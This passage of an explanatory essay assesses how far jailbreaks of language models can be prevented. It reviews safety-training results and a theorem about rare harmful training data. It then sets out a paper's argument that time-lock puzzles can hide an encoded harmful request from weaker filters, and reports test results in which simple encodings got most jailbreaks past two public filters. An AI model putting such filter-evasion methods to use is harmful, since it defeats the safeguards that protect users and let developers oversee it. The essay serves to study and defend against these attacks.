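Su and colleagues also proposed an improvement to safety training. The usual method penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, even on harmful requests, where the developer wants that behaviour to change. They added a safety instruction to those requests when calculating the penalty, so that the model would stay close to a safer version of its earlier behaviour. Averaged over many attacks, the success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one public set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 6.8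 to 6.6. This is useful progress, but it is far from the solution davidad had in mind.

Another of their theorems suggests how a developer might protect a narrow subject from jailbreaks. It shows that a well-trained model will imitate harmful material in its training data, but the guarantee weakens as the material gets rarer. On a scale from 0 (perfect imitation) to 1 (no imitation), the model's average error on harmful prompts is at most its overall error divided by the share of training prompts that are harmful. With an overall error of 0.01, the limit is 0.1 if 10% of the prompts are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the limit is 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any imitation. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data may therefore end up with a model that can reveal little of it, even when jailbroken.

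### Filters that do less work than the model

The proofs by Wolf, Su and their colleagues are about the model itself, but developers now also rely on separate filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) covers those filters, with an argument that uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

The standard puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after each division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77, and squaring ten times starting from 2 gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by multiplying 6 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 60, finding the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 60, which is 4, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. With large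 primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still fast, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. As far as cryptographers know, extra computers don't help.

Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a time-consuming puzzle as the key. The attacker then writes a prompt that reads like an ordinary one but encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request in its arbitrary choices of wording. A model that can recover those choices, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request will then carry it out. A filter that has much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without solving it, can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

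The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't look inside the model. It also relies on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to behave this way. They prove that such a model exists, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. They reply that an outside regulator who can't inspect a company's model would need a filter that works for any model, including a strange one. This is a good argument against relying on outside filters alone, but it is weaker when a company filters its own model and knows how that model behaves.

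They also show that a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only if the harm in an answer is very hard to detect. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. If harm is easy to recognise, they acknowledge, an output filter is trivial to build. Kim and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with the word "purple". Instructions for making a nerve agent are probably closer to the easy case, at least for a filter that knows some chemistry.

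Ball and colleagues also tested two small public filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts with simple encodings, those rates rose to as high as 88% and 92%. The attack worked because the model could decode the text and the filter apparently could not. Wei and colleagues had warned about this gap. Both filters were much weaker than those Anthropic and OpenAI use.

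Ball and colleagues concluded that a safe filter needs about as much computing power as the model, along with access to its internals. A company can provide both for its own model, though this would be expensive. A filter with less computing power might also be enough, because the puzzles are guaranteed to defeat only filters that are much slower than the model. If the model can perform *t* steps, the guarantee usually covers filters limited to *t* raised to some power below 1. For example, if the model can perform a trillion steps and the power is one half, the guarantee covers filters limited to a million steps. Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, so the gap between them and the model was much smaller than in this example.

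### What a company can do around the model

None of these proofs rules out what davidad predicted. His definition was about what users could get through an API. Besides training the model and filtering its prompts, a company that controls the API can limit how many attempts each customer makes, watch for suspicious patterns, and close accounts.

Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts, the example threshold above, and the company bans an account after ten suspicious attempts. The attacker's chance of success per account is then about 1%. If opening an account takes a minute, the attacker can open 100 in an afternoon. If the company checks each customer's identity, most attackers will have to give up after one account. The Manifold reply about checking customers was therefore a better answer to Foster's question than it might have seemed, and the market's participants were right to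 argue over whether bans should count.

A ban doesn't stop an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt, or one who uses a universal jailbreak developed on another model. A low success rate can also still mean many successes. If 10,000 people each use up one account in this example, about 100 of them will get a harmful answer.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued during the dispute over Claude Fable 5 that a jailbreak should be judged by how much risk it creates. By that standard, a company could reasonably call the problem solved if 100 successful jailbreaks each produced a phishing email, but not if even one produced a workable plan for a pandemic. To address the pandemic risk, the company would need either a far lower success rate or a model that never learned how to make the pathogen.
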